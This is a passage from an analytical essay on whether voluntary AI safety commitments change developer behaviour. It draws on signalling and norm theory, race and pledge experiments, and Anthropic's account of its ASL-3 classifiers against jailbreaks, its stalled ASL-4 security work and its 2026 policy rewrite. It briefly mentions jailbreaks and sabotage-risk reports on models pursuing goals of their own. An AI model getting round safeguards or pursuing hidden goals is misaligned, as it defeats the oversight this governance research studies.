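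Quek tested the four kinds of cost in experiments. Tied hands, sunk costs and instalments made a sender more believable when the costs were high, but worked no better than a free statement when they were low. Only reducible costs helped even when they were low. If people judge companies as Quek's participants judged senders, which is far from certain, a commitment with an expected cost of $4 million might persuade them no more than a press release would.

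Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them, and they describe two further ways a tied-hands commitment can fail. The gain from breaking a promise may grow to exceed a penalty that looked large when the government made the promise, and leaders may be replaced or change their goals. Companies face smaller versions of both problems. A model that reaches the threshold may be worth far more than anyone expected when the company made its commitment, and the executives who made it may have left.

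### Spending before the trigger

Outside tests, audits and stronger security cost money now, so an observer can learn as much from them ten years from the trigger as one year from it. They are informative if their net cost is lower for careful developers. Suppose a testing programme costs $60 million. A careful developer values the results at $30 million, while a careless one has no use for them. With B at $50 million, the careful developer gains $20 million by paying for the programme and the careless one would lose $10 million, so only the careful developer pays.

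If the programme costs $40 million, the careless developer buys it too. Its tests are then no evidence of its intentions, but it has still run them, and security measures bought for show still protect against theft. Such copying is therefore bad for an observer who wants to know which developers are careful, but good for a government that wants better security.

For a signal to work, careful developers must gain more from sending it than careless ones do. Patell and Guest point out that sunk costs fail as signals when a bad actor has more to gain from being believed, because it will then copy the good one. Rosenstock sees a dilemma, because companies can send inexpensive signals without changing much and may be unable to afford expensive ones in a competitive market. The expense must also be tied to the trait being signaled. Passing a SOC 2 audit to satisfy business customers is weak evidence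 of how a company's managers think about biological weapons.

A developer that spends money to make its commitment credible will also favour work that outsiders can see. It may publish an outside tester's report while neglecting routine internal monitoring that would catch more problems. It may also time the work for a funding round or the weeks after public criticism, regardless of how close it is to the threshold.

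### How a practice becomes a norm

A company may copy a practice because comparable companies follow it, without trying to persuade anyone. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modelled people who join in once a certain number of others have done so. Granovetter called this number a person's threshold, but it is called a tipping number here to avoid confusion with capability thresholds. In a crowd of 100 people with tipping numbers from 0 to 99, one each, the person with 0 starts a riot and everyone else joins in turn. If the person with tipping number 1 had 2 instead, only the first person would riot.

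By the same arithmetic, sixteen AI companies with tipping numbers of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 15 would all adopt safety frameworks. If the company at 1 had a tipping number of 2 instead, only the company at 0 would adopt one, even though the average tipping number would rise only from 7.5 to 7.56. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit Granovetter with shifting attention from the average level of interest in joining to its distribution. The number of published frameworks is therefore a poor guide to how much the companies care about the risk.

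The model also shows how a norm can collapse. If the leader among the sixteen abandons its framework, the company that needed fifteen others sees only fourteen and drops out. That leaves too few for the next most reluctant company, and so on until no frameworks remain. But if no company needs more than ten others, the remaining fifteen keep their frameworks without the leader. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* reports that Thomas Schelling, who worked on similar models at about the same time, found that they may have several stable outcomes. A developer could therefore delete its own clause and keep testing because everyone else still tests.

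*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how norms spread among states. Committed advocates first persuade a few governments. Once about a third have adopted the norm, others follow more quickly because they want legitimacy and esteem, and eventually people stop thinking of the practice as a choice. Some adopters matter more than others. A ban on landmines needs the support of the countries that make them, and a norm of testing AI models probably depends more on the leading laboratories than on many minor signatories.

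Organisations in the same field also grow alike for reasons that have little to do with how well a practice works. DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, attribute this to pressure from those an organisation depends on, imitation under uncertainty, and shared professional standards. AI developers are susceptible to all three. They have no settled method for judging dangerous capabilities, so copying a respected competitor is an easy way to choose one, and researchers who change jobs bring their habits with them. These influences could lead a company that has made no commitment to run biology tests years before it has any direct incentive.

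An announcement could also lead another company to copy only the document. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations often adopt formal structures to appear legitimate while keeping their daily work separate from them. An AI company could similarly publish thresholds and appoint a responsible officer without giving that officer a budget or the power to delay a release. Followers are especially likely to do this, since most of the promised safeguards don't yet apply to them and an empty framework looks much the same as a serious one. An observer would have to look at staffing, spending and release dates to tell the difference.

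### The race to the top

Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", in which AI companies have an incentive to strengthen their safeguards. Holden Karnofsky (2024) made a related case for publicity, arguing that the more attention these commitments attract, the faster a mature framework can develop. He has since revised his account of the race. The argument for the race rests on several premises, each open to objection.

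The race-to-the-top argument assumes that rivals gain by matching a careful company. In Farrell and Rabin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two partners get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if both slack. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. Slacking is always better for the individual, so a promise to work hard achieves nothing. Customers or regulators could change the payoffs, but to create a race to the top they would have to penalize the less careful company, not just reward the more careful one. If hard work stands for care, a bonus of 2 for the more careful company produces one careful company and one careless one, since the second gets 8 by slacking and only 7 by matching the first. A penalty of 2 for the less careful company makes it worthwhile to match a careful rival, but if both companies are careless, neither gains by becoming careful alone.

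Even then, companies have to trust each other. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with two hunters who get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. A hunter should therefore hunt stag only if more than 87.5% sure that the other will too. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that talk cannot provide that confidence, because each hunter wants the other to hunt stag regardless of their own plans. Farrell and Rabin suspect that talk would help a good deal anyway, and cite evidence that real people cooperate more than the theory predicts. Talk might build enough trust between two laboratories whose staff know each other, but a promise between laboratories in rival countries is harder to believe.

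The race also requires an audience that can recognise good safeguards. With no standard audit of safety frameworks, outsiders may reward the best-written document, and companies will then compete on the writing.

The theory also assumes that companies match the rival that does more. But a rival may do only enough to satisfy the audience, and the leader may notice and do less itself. Anthropic once had an exception that would have allowed it to do less if competitors lacked equivalent safeguards.

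Finally, the reward has to remain large enough as models become more valuable. If customers modestly prefer careful suppliers, that might pay for testing when the threshold is years away, but it would probably not cover the cost of a six-month pause when a competitor is about to release a stronger model. The race may therefore encourage cheap, early precautions more than the expensive ones the commitments are meant to secure.

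In its own assessment, Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies later introduced comparable classifiers for biological weapons. A race to the top could explain this, but so could companies copying only the form of the policy or sharing an expectation of regulation. The classifiers are better evidence of a race to the top than the documents because they take real work to build and run. However, the companies that needed them were already close to the biological threshold, so the direct incentive could also explain why they introduced them.

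Anthropic had also hoped to use the thresholds to build agreement about the risks and persuade other companies and governments to act. It concedes that this mostly failed because ambiguous test results were enough to justify its own precautions but made a weak case to anyone else.

### Preparing for a law

A developer may also prepare because it expects a law. This incentive depends on when the law will arrive and whom it will cover, so it can be strong even for a company that is far from every capability threshold. Suppose a company sees an even chance that a law will take effect in two years, and being unprepared for it would cost $50 million. Preparing for the law is worth $16 million to the company today, which is almost four times what preparing for the threshold is worth if the company is eight years from its trigger.

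Published commitments can strengthen this incentive by giving legislators a model to copy. Anthropic hoped for this, and says the principles behind voluntary frameworks helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European code of practice. A law modelled on such commitments would also bind companies that had made none. But voluntary promises could also delay a law if legislators take uninformative signatures as proof that companies are already behaving well, which gives a company that fears regulation a reason to sign.

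Signals and norms can both lead a developer to run the same test or audit. To tell them apart, it helps to know which other developers are doing it, when they started, and whether they stop once the commitment ends.

| Route | Who changes | Which acts | When | If the developer removes its clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct incentive | Signers that expect the clause to bind them | Slow safeguards first; possibly weaker testing | In the last few years before the trigger, depending on lead time | The change stops |
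| Standing duty | Every signer the clause covers | Only what the clause names | From the first day | The change stops, unless staff have another reason to continue |
| Signalling | Developers with an audience worth persuading, signers or not | Visible spending on outside tests, audits and security | At any distance, especially around funding rounds and criticism | The spending continues while the audience rewards it |
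| Norm | Companies that compare themselves with adopters, signers or not | Practices common among their peers | Once enough peers have adopted them | The practice continues if enough peers keep it |
| Form without practice | Mostly followers | Documents and job titles, with budgets unchanged | Once a framework becomes expected | The document changes and daily work does not |
| Race to the top | Close rivals of the leader | Safeguards similar to the leader's | Soon after the leader acts | Rivals may weaken theirs too |
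| Anticipation of law | Companies the law would cover | Acts the law is likely to require, and lobbying | As the law approaches, at any distance from the trigger | Preparation continues |

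## Laboratory experiments and simulations of races and pledges

No published experiment seems to have tested a capability-threshold commitment directly. In related work, researchers have studied races in which players gain speed by taking risks, and groups whose members make non-binding pledges to avoid a shared disaster. These experiments avoid much of the selection problem because the experimenter decides who faces which incentives.

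### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online participants, who each played a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points in each round, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, while Safe earned 1 and 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race averaged nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

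Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback that would wipe out their earnings from the race. This risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. A player who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds under the 60% maximum faced a 20% risk. Only players who won or tied could suffer the setback.

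The researchers preregistered the hypotheses that people would play more safely under the 90% maximum than under the 60% one, and that their appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, would predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither hypothesis. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, an average of 56% of choices from the second round on were Unsafe in both the 60% and 90% treatments. The average was 64% in the 10% treatment, but the researchers added that treatment after seeing the earlier results. Its participants also came from a different mix of countries. South Africans made up 69% of them, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment.

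The payoffs may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who makes a single Unsafe move wins the whole prize and earns 110.4 points in total, unless a setback occurs. The risk of a setback is 6.7% under the 60% maximum and 10% under the 90% maximum, so expected earnings are 103 and 99 points. Staying Safe and tying earns 59 points, so the incentive to edge ahead is almost the same in both treatments.

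When the researchers looked for patterns they had not predicted, the clearest was that participants chose Unsafe more often when their rival had just done so. For a player who had just played Safe, the coefficient in the fullest regression was 0.607, which means the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after the rival played Unsafe as after the rival played Safe. If the chance of choosing Unsafe were 50% after a Safe move by the rival, it would be about 65% after an Unsafe move. The effect was weaker in the type of model the researchers had registered in advance, with a coefficient of 0.28 and a p-value of 0.057.

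The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was behind multiplied the odds of Unsafe play by about 1.3. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the regression left out the player's first-round choice. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect reversed, so that being further behind lowered the odds of Unsafe play.

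*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026), co-written by both researchers behind the experiment, reanalysed the data and also found that the rival's last move was the best predictor. It sorted participants into four rough types, and only 5.6% were in the type that tried to catch up. When language models played the game, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time in the first five rounds and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people, so the models are poor substitutes for human participants.

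These results suggest that the leader's visible conduct may matter more to a developer far behind than its own distance from the threshold. Such a developer would be more likely to cut corners if it saw the leader doing so. But the regressions show associations, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading them as causal. Players who fall behind in the game also have a good chance of catching up. The gap after nine rounds is at most 4.5 steps, and a player half a step behind can draw level with one Unsafe move. A company two years behind can't catch up in one move, and might give up on racing altogether.

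The game does reproduce one feature of a laggard's position. Losers never suffer the setback, so a player who expects to lose can take the higher payments for Unsafe play at no risk. Threshold commitments similarly place their heaviest burdens on developers that reach the threshold. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also models a race in which the leader may pause but a firm strictly behind always races.

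No treatment let players make a commitment, so the experiment measures the pressure a commitment would have to overcome. Fernández Domingos and Han list commitments among the mechanisms future experiments should test.

### A simulation in which players can commit

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) had already added commitments to a mathematical model of a similar race. Simulated players meet in pairs, and the more successful strategies spread because other players copy them. Before racing, two players can agree to play Safe in every round. If they do, a player who then plays Unsafe may lose speed as a punishment.

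| Strategy | Signs? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe signer | Yes | Plays Safe if the other player signs, Unsafe otherwise; never punishes |
| Punishing signer | Yes | Does the same, but slows down a partner who cheats, at some cost to its own speed |
| Cheat | Yes | Always plays Unsafe |
| Safe non-signer | No | Always plays Safe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always plays Unsafe |

Whether commitments help depends on p, the chance that a setback destroys the winnings of a player who always plays Unsafe. Let Unsafe play be s times as fast as Safe play, and suppose the final prize is so large that the smaller payments can be ignored. Measured per round, with the prize for a Safe winner set at 1, two Safe players get 1/2 each. Two Unsafe players finish sooner but may lose everything, so each expects (1 − p)s/2. The pair therefore does better by playing Safe if

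p > 1 − 1/s

An Unsafe player who meets a Safe one expects (1 − p)s and leaves the other with nothing. Against an even mix of both types, Safe play does better only if 1/2 is greater than (1 − p)s · 3/2, which means

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, the two limits are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, players choose Safe even without an agreement. Commitments can help between the limits, where all players would be better off playing Safe but Unsafe play spreads anyway. In the lower part of this range, punishing signers become the most common type. They play Unsafe against anyone who refuses to sign, so open risk-takers cannot exploit them. In the upper part, safe non-signers are the most common type instead.

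When the risk of a setback is below 33%, open risk-takers dominate. Han and colleagues consider this a good outcome, because a rule that punished all risk-taking would suppress innovation that benefits the players. But the model includes only the players' own payoffs. If a setback could also harm the public, as a biological weapon would, society would want safe development starting at a lower risk.

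Commitments work best in the simulation when punishers lose little speed by punishing. If a punisher gives up 0.3 of its own speed to take 1 from a cheat, signers keep cheats under control. If it loses as much speed as it takes, some cheats survive. Punishment by an outside institution produces similar results, although they are weaker in the middle range if the institution halves the penalty.

Unlike the signers, a company that publishes a safety framework usually makes its promise alone. Its rivals may not find out if it cheats, and they have no direct way to slow it down if it does. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a violator's reputation could serve as the punishment, but this would require outsiders to detect the violation. Anthropic's former exception for less careful competitors loosely resembles the signers' refusal to play Safe alone. That refusal may not be essential, since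 safety outcomes were similar in a variant where signers played Safe with everyone.

The simulated promise also applies from the first round, so the model cannot show whether a promise that takes effect years later would change behavior in the meantime.

A promise could also depend on how many others join. Flores and Han (2024), in *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives*, simulated groups whose commitment takes effect only if enough members sign. When violators were punished, cooperation was most likely to survive if the required number of signers was intermediate, but it reached its highest level if that number was high.

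### Pledges before a shared threshold

Experiments on climate cooperation test more directly whether people act on a promise before reaching a threshold. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 German students played in 40 groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each group member €0.05, but if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and announced how much they meant to give, knowing that neither was binding.

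In one treatment the students knew the threshold was 150. In another they knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the number after they had contributed. The other two treatments made the size of the loss uncertain, and one of them also made the threshold uncertain.

| Treatment (10 groups each) | Average pledge per student | Average contribution per student | Groups that avoided the loss |
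|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss known | 14.7 | 15.1 | 8 |
| Only the loss uncertain | 14.4 | 15.6 | 10 |
| Only the threshold uncertain | 15.8 | 7.7 | 0 |
| Both uncertain | 15.5 | 8.0 | 0 |

Uncertainty about the threshold halved contributions but barely changed pledges. When students knew both the threshold and the loss, 98% gave at least what they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% gave less than they had pledged.

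The incentives explain much of this, as students mostly kept their promises when it was in their own interest. Suppose the threshold is 150, everyone has promised 15 chips, and the others keep their promises. A student who gives only 10 saves €4.75 after allowing for the lost return, but loses €15 because the group misses the threshold. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, an extra €1 chip is worth at most €0.20 to the student who gives it (€0.05 in return and €0.15 from the lower risk of loss), though it would be worth €2 to the group as a whole.

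Every group in this experiment made pledges, so the experiment cannot show what effect the pledges had. It does show that pledges can be a poor predictor of behavior when people don't know where the danger begins, which is often true of AI capabilities. The comparison with AI is also loose because crossing the threshold in the experiment hurt every student in the group, whereas crossing a capability threshold mainly creates duties for the company that made the commitment.

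A small amount of uncertainty is enough to undermine cooperation. Barrett and Dannenberg repeated the game with narrower ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) report in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* that no group avoided the loss when the threshold lay between 140 and 160, but four out of ten groups did when it lay between 145 and 155.

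Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether better information partway through a game could restore cooperation. They had 240 people play ten rounds in groups of six, with pledges before the first and sixth rounds. In three of the four treatments, players initially knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. In one of these, they learned before round six that it lay between $108 and $132. Contributions rose and disaster became less likely, though not reliably so. Narrowing the range only to $84–156 did not have this effect. If AI developers behave similarly, a vague threshold might produce little preparation until late, when tests show more clearly where the danger lies.

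Two older experiments that Hurlstone and colleagues describe are more encouraging, and both used a known threshold. Tavoni and colleagues forced the richer players to give nothing in the first three rounds, then compared groups with and without pledges. Pledges greatly increased the chance of avoiding disaster, because the richer players could signal that they would make up the difference. Milinski and colleagues added an intermediate target halfway through the game. Contributions rose as the target approached and fell sharply afterwards, but the groups were modestly more likely to reach the final target. An early milestone in a safety framework might likewise prompt earlier work without sustaining it.

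### Does reviewing pledges help?

*An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested whether criticism from other players makes people contribute more. The experiment had 195 students in 39 groups of five. Each student had 20 chips, and the threshold was uncertain, between 50 and 100 chips. Each group set a target, then its members made individual pledges and contributed in two stages. In three of the four treatments, players also graded one another on the German school scale, either after the pledges, between the two contributions or at the end. The grades did not affect payments.

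Review increased pledges in all three treatments, at least weakly, and significantly increased group targets in two of them. It had no statistically significant effect on contributions. The largest difference in contributions came when students knew the grading would happen at the end. Contributions were then 19% higher than without review (p = 0.112), and the average probability of disaster was 62% instead of 84%. With only about ten groups per treatment, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of this size, but the evidence that review raised pledges and targets is stronger than the evidence that it raised contributions.

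Early contributions were a better sign of success than pledges alone. Groups that gave at least 75 chips in total had hardly any members who contributed five chips or fewer in the first stage, while groups that gave 50 or fewer had an average of 1.7 such members. Other students saw these low contributions and reduced their own in the second stage. High pledges were common in successful groups, but many students who pledged a lot gave little.

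The wider evidence is mixed. Lippert and Tremewan's *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory* (2021) studied a different procedure, adapted from a bargaining model, and found that it increased efficiency in every setting tested. They suggest that the procedure lets conditional cooperators, who cooperate only if others do, test their partners without risk. Koch and Lange's *Making and breaking promises* (2026) found that people made cautious pledges when they were unsure what keeping them would cost, and that review made the pledges larger. Goeschl and Soldà's *(Un)Trustworthy pledges and cooperation in social dilemmas* (2024) describes the earlier evidence on whether pledges improve cooperation as inconclusive.

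### What short games can show about companies

These games are most useful for showing how a change in incentives affects people who understand the rules. Dannenberg acknowledges in EfD's *Climate negotiations relying on "dangerous" thresholds will not succeed* that real negotiations are more complex than the games, but argues that the basic incentive problem is the same. The collapse of contributions under an uncertain threshold is good evidence of this kind, because the drop was large and resulted from a change the experimenters made.

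The size of an effect is much less likely to carry over to AI companies. Participants in the race experiment could earn a bonus of up to £5, whereas an AI company might lose hundreds of millions of dollars by holding back a model. Companies also have lawyers, boards and reputations that outlast a single decision, which could make them more or less likely than a student to keep a promise.

People may also keep promises for reasons that don't apply to organisations. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, tried to distinguish a preference for keeping one's word from a dislike of failing to meet others' expectations. Either motive could influence an executive who made a commitment personally, but would probably influence a successor less.

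The biggest gap in the experiments is that they provide almost no evidence on how the direct incentive weakens the further away the threshold is. A participant finishes the race experiment in about twenty minutes, so a loss in the last round matters almost as much as one in the first, but a developer eight years from a threshold can discount the loss or rewrite the promise.

### The missing experiment

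The most direct test of how pledges affect followers would have a laggard observe a leader making a conditional pledge. The closest existing test is probably *Leading by example versus leading by words in voluntary contribution experiments* (Dannenberg, 2015). In that study, leaders who contributed before the rest of their group significantly increased cooperation, while leaders who only made a non-binding pledge had small effects. But the leaders pledged what they would give in the same game, and their pledges did not depend on reaching a threshold.

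Researchers could adapt the 2026 race game by giving one player a three-step head start and setting a threshold at step twelve. The leader could promise to play only Safe after crossing it. Researchers would show this promise to a random half of the laggards and measure how often laggards in each group played Unsafe before either player reached the threshold. Since laggards seem to respond to what their rivals do, both groups should face the same moves, perhaps replayed from earlier races. Otherwise, leaders who promised more might also play more safely, and researchers could not separate the effect of the promise from the effect of the leader's moves. Comparing leaders who could make a promise with leaders who could not would show whether promising changes how leaders themselves play before the threshold.

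Moving the line further away would test whether the effect fades with distance, and letting some leaders withdraw the promise would test how much its permanence matters. If choices vary as much as they did in the 2026 data, detecting a difference of eight percentage points between the two halves would take about 135 laggards in each. Paying these laggards would cost less than £2,000 at the 2026 experiment's maximum of £7 a person.

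## What people inside Anthropic report

Anthropic's staff have described at length how a threshold commitment affected their work. No other developer's staff, including those at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, seem to have done so. Nearly everything known about how these commitments work inside a company therefore comes from a company that was already worried about the risks such commitments address. The most detailed account is by Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its policy. He joined the company full-time in January 2025, led the rewriting of the policy, and published his account on 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 took effect.

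The original idea was partly Karnofsky's, so he has a reason to credit it with results. But he had also pushed for about a year to replace Anthropic's version of it, which may incline him to find fault. Several of the things he reports embarrass him or his employer, and those are the easiest to believe.

### Work on ASL-3

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reports that a year earlier, about 8% of Anthropic's employees were working on security or related areas. The security team was already building the controls on access to the model weights. It expected the full standard to change every part of employees' daily work, and spent a good deal of time with researchers trying to avoid slowing them down. Other teams were developing tests and researching classifiers. Anthropic said that the policy had brought up projects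 it might otherwise have noticed later or never discussed, and that many teams' recent objectives came directly from the policy.

Anthropic wrote this post before it knew when a model would need ASL-3, so hindsight cannot have shaped it, but the wish for good publicity may have. It appeared a day before companies signed the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic hoped the post would encourage others to adopt frameworks. Anthropic also expected the share of its staff working on security to grow as its models became more valuable to attackers, and that growing value alone would have been a reason to hire security staff.

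In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans for ASL-3, which included classifiers, slower monitoring for misuse, and quick patching of newly discovered jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions). It switched the classifiers on seven months later. In the October update, Anthropic also admitted small breaches of its testing rules. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Staff evidently kept fairly close to the schedule. Anthropic responded to the delay by extending the testing interval from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

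Karnofsky's main example of the policy's success is resistance to jailbreaks. He believes that Anthropic's models are harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than they would have been without something very like the policy. Researchers prioritized classifiers that block such requests largely because the policy put pressure on them to. Using the classifiers across the company took much more coordination. Engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers, and keep both up to date as each changed. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, decided who should get exemptions, and made sure partners selling the models ran the same protections.

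Many of these people had other priorities, and some had their own views about what was dangerous. But they all knew from the policy that the company's leaders had publicly chosen this goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with different departments to coordinate the work. Anthropic calls this a *forcing function*, a public goal that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off. For it to work, staff don't have to believe that the company would stop training models. They only have to know that missing the goal would embarrass the company and annoy their managers.

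Concern about biological weapons would probably have led some of Anthropic's researchers to build classifiers even without the policy. Karnofsky argues that this would not have been enough, because many things have to go right at once and protection is weak if only some teams treat jailbreaks as a priority. The policy therefore plausibly added something to individual concern, although this is one person's judgement about what would have happened otherwise. He is also unsure whether the goal deserved all the effort it received.

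The protection was incomplete. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that document, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and raised its past estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. By then, ASL-3 had been in force for about fifteen months. A public goal can lead a developer to build a safeguard without ensuring that anyone checks closely enough whether it works.

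Karnofsky's verdict on the policy's security effects is mixed. The policy sped up hiring and drew more attention to protecting the weights, especially through limits on how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems. He considers those limits a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. Employees also disagreed about what the security standard meant. Some thought it required stopping even a technically sophisticated colleague with authorised access from stealing the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time Anthropic had.

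In May 2025, the month ASL-3 took effect, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the standard. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it may only have settled an ambiguity. But a developer that reached the trigger with part of a safeguard unfinished would also have a motive to narrow the requirement then.

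### Why work on ASL-4 stalled

By early 2026 the next thresholds included CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme, and AI R&D-5, for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Staff generally understood the policy to require Anthropic to protect its weights against state-backed attackers once its models crossed these thresholds. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching these capabilities within two years.

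Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time unless Anthropic paused development, perhaps for years, or restricted its models so severely that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged that the strictest level of weight security was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

He reports that the urgency of the ASL-3 work disappeared. Staff could gamble on long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope that regulation or slow progress would spare them from having to meet the requirement. He also felt enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, because any other finding could have badly damaged the company with little visible benefit to the public. He doesn't think Anthropic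 made any unreasonable calls, but outsiders have no good way to check.

| | ASL-3 | ASL-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Main adversary | People with basic technical training, and thieves without state backing | States and state-backed groups |
| Safeguards set out in advance | In detail | Hardly at all |
| Time to the trigger | One year in May 2024, as it turned out | Possibly less than two years in February 2026 |
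| Could Anthropic build them without a long pause? | Yes, at reasonable cost | No, in Karnofsky's view |
| Reported effect on staff | New classifiers and access controls, with many teams involved | Little urgency, and pressure to find models below the threshold |

Effort could make Anthropic ready for ASL-3 but, as far as its staff could see, not for ASL-4, and this explains the contrast better than how far away each threshold was. A developer that sees no way to get ready gains little from starting the work and a lot from not finding that it has reached the threshold, which are the two problems Karnofsky describes. Distance explains less because Anthropic already had 8% of its staff on security when ASL-3 was a year away, and ASL-4 may have been less than two years away when its staff could see no way forward. In the illustrative model above, being ready for a trigger two years away is still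 worth $141 million.

Two cases from one company cannot settle the question, because ASL-4 was further away, harder and vaguer than ASL-3 at the same time. Anthropic had deliberately left the higher levels largely undefined until it understood the models better, so staff had no concrete list of requirements to work through.

Karnofsky concludes that a public target works best when it is ambitious but achievable, and when the company can be confident that reaching it is worth the effort. By analogy, he says he would run five kilometres faster trying to beat his own record than the world record. But the danger a model poses does not depend on which safety measures a company can achieve. The old targets came from estimates of what would make a dangerous model safe, and a company that drops such a target may still build the model. The company also has to decide for itself what is achievable,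 and one less concerned about safety would probably set easier goals.

### When tests cannot settle the question

Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. More than nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

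Evidence this weak was enough for ASL-3, because Anthropic had the safeguards ready. It would hardly justify a pause of several years.

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk from models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic did much of this work anyway. When it released Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every clearly stronger model, and it published one for Opus 4.6. The report was a precaution taken below the threshold, though a far less expensive one than security that could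 withstand attacks by states.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Karnofsky thinks the old policy's list of thresholds and safeguards was meant to recommend what would make AI safe worldwide, provide a framework for judging risk in public, and push Anthropic to build safeguards. Version 3.0 separates these purposes. The strictest safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry. *Risk Reports*, due every three to six months, assess the danger from Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally. A *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists dated goals, which Anthropic calls public but not binding.

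Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the AI governance institute GovAI, that Anthropic no longer implies it will pause if it cannot keep risks acceptable. Anthropic now only recommends that the industry protect model weights against state-level theft. It used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals did less, but it now starts from weaker ones and will adopt the strict ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead. It still promises to maintain ASL-3 protections for models past its chemical and biological thresholds.

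Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the update, mainly because losing the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to others, and they doubt a Risk Report admitting unacceptable risk would have the same effect. They became more positive on closer reading. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise Anthropic would not keep. But they object that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

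Other critics are harsher. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new text as making almost no meaningful commitments about which models the company will release. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* lists Anthropic among the leading companies retreating from earlier commitments, but gives it the highest overall grade, a C+. One reader of Karnofsky's account had expected the commitments to weaken and was more disappointed by an apparent shirking of responsibility for getting governments to regulate. Williams and Freund similarly argue that if Anthropic cannot be safe alone because its rivals won't slow down, by its own argument it is obliged to push harder for regulation.

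Karnofsky replies that no leading company would have slowed down by much because of a policy like this, so little is lost by admitting it. This fits a little awkwardly with his account of ASL-4, because if nobody expected Anthropic to pause, it is not obvious why staff felt so much pressure to avoid a finding that required a pause. The most likely explanation is that crossing the threshold would have forced the company either to stop or to publicly break a well-known promise, and both would have hurt. If so, the clause did put pressure on the company, affecting its assessment of the models as well as its safeguards.

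### Goals without a pause behind them

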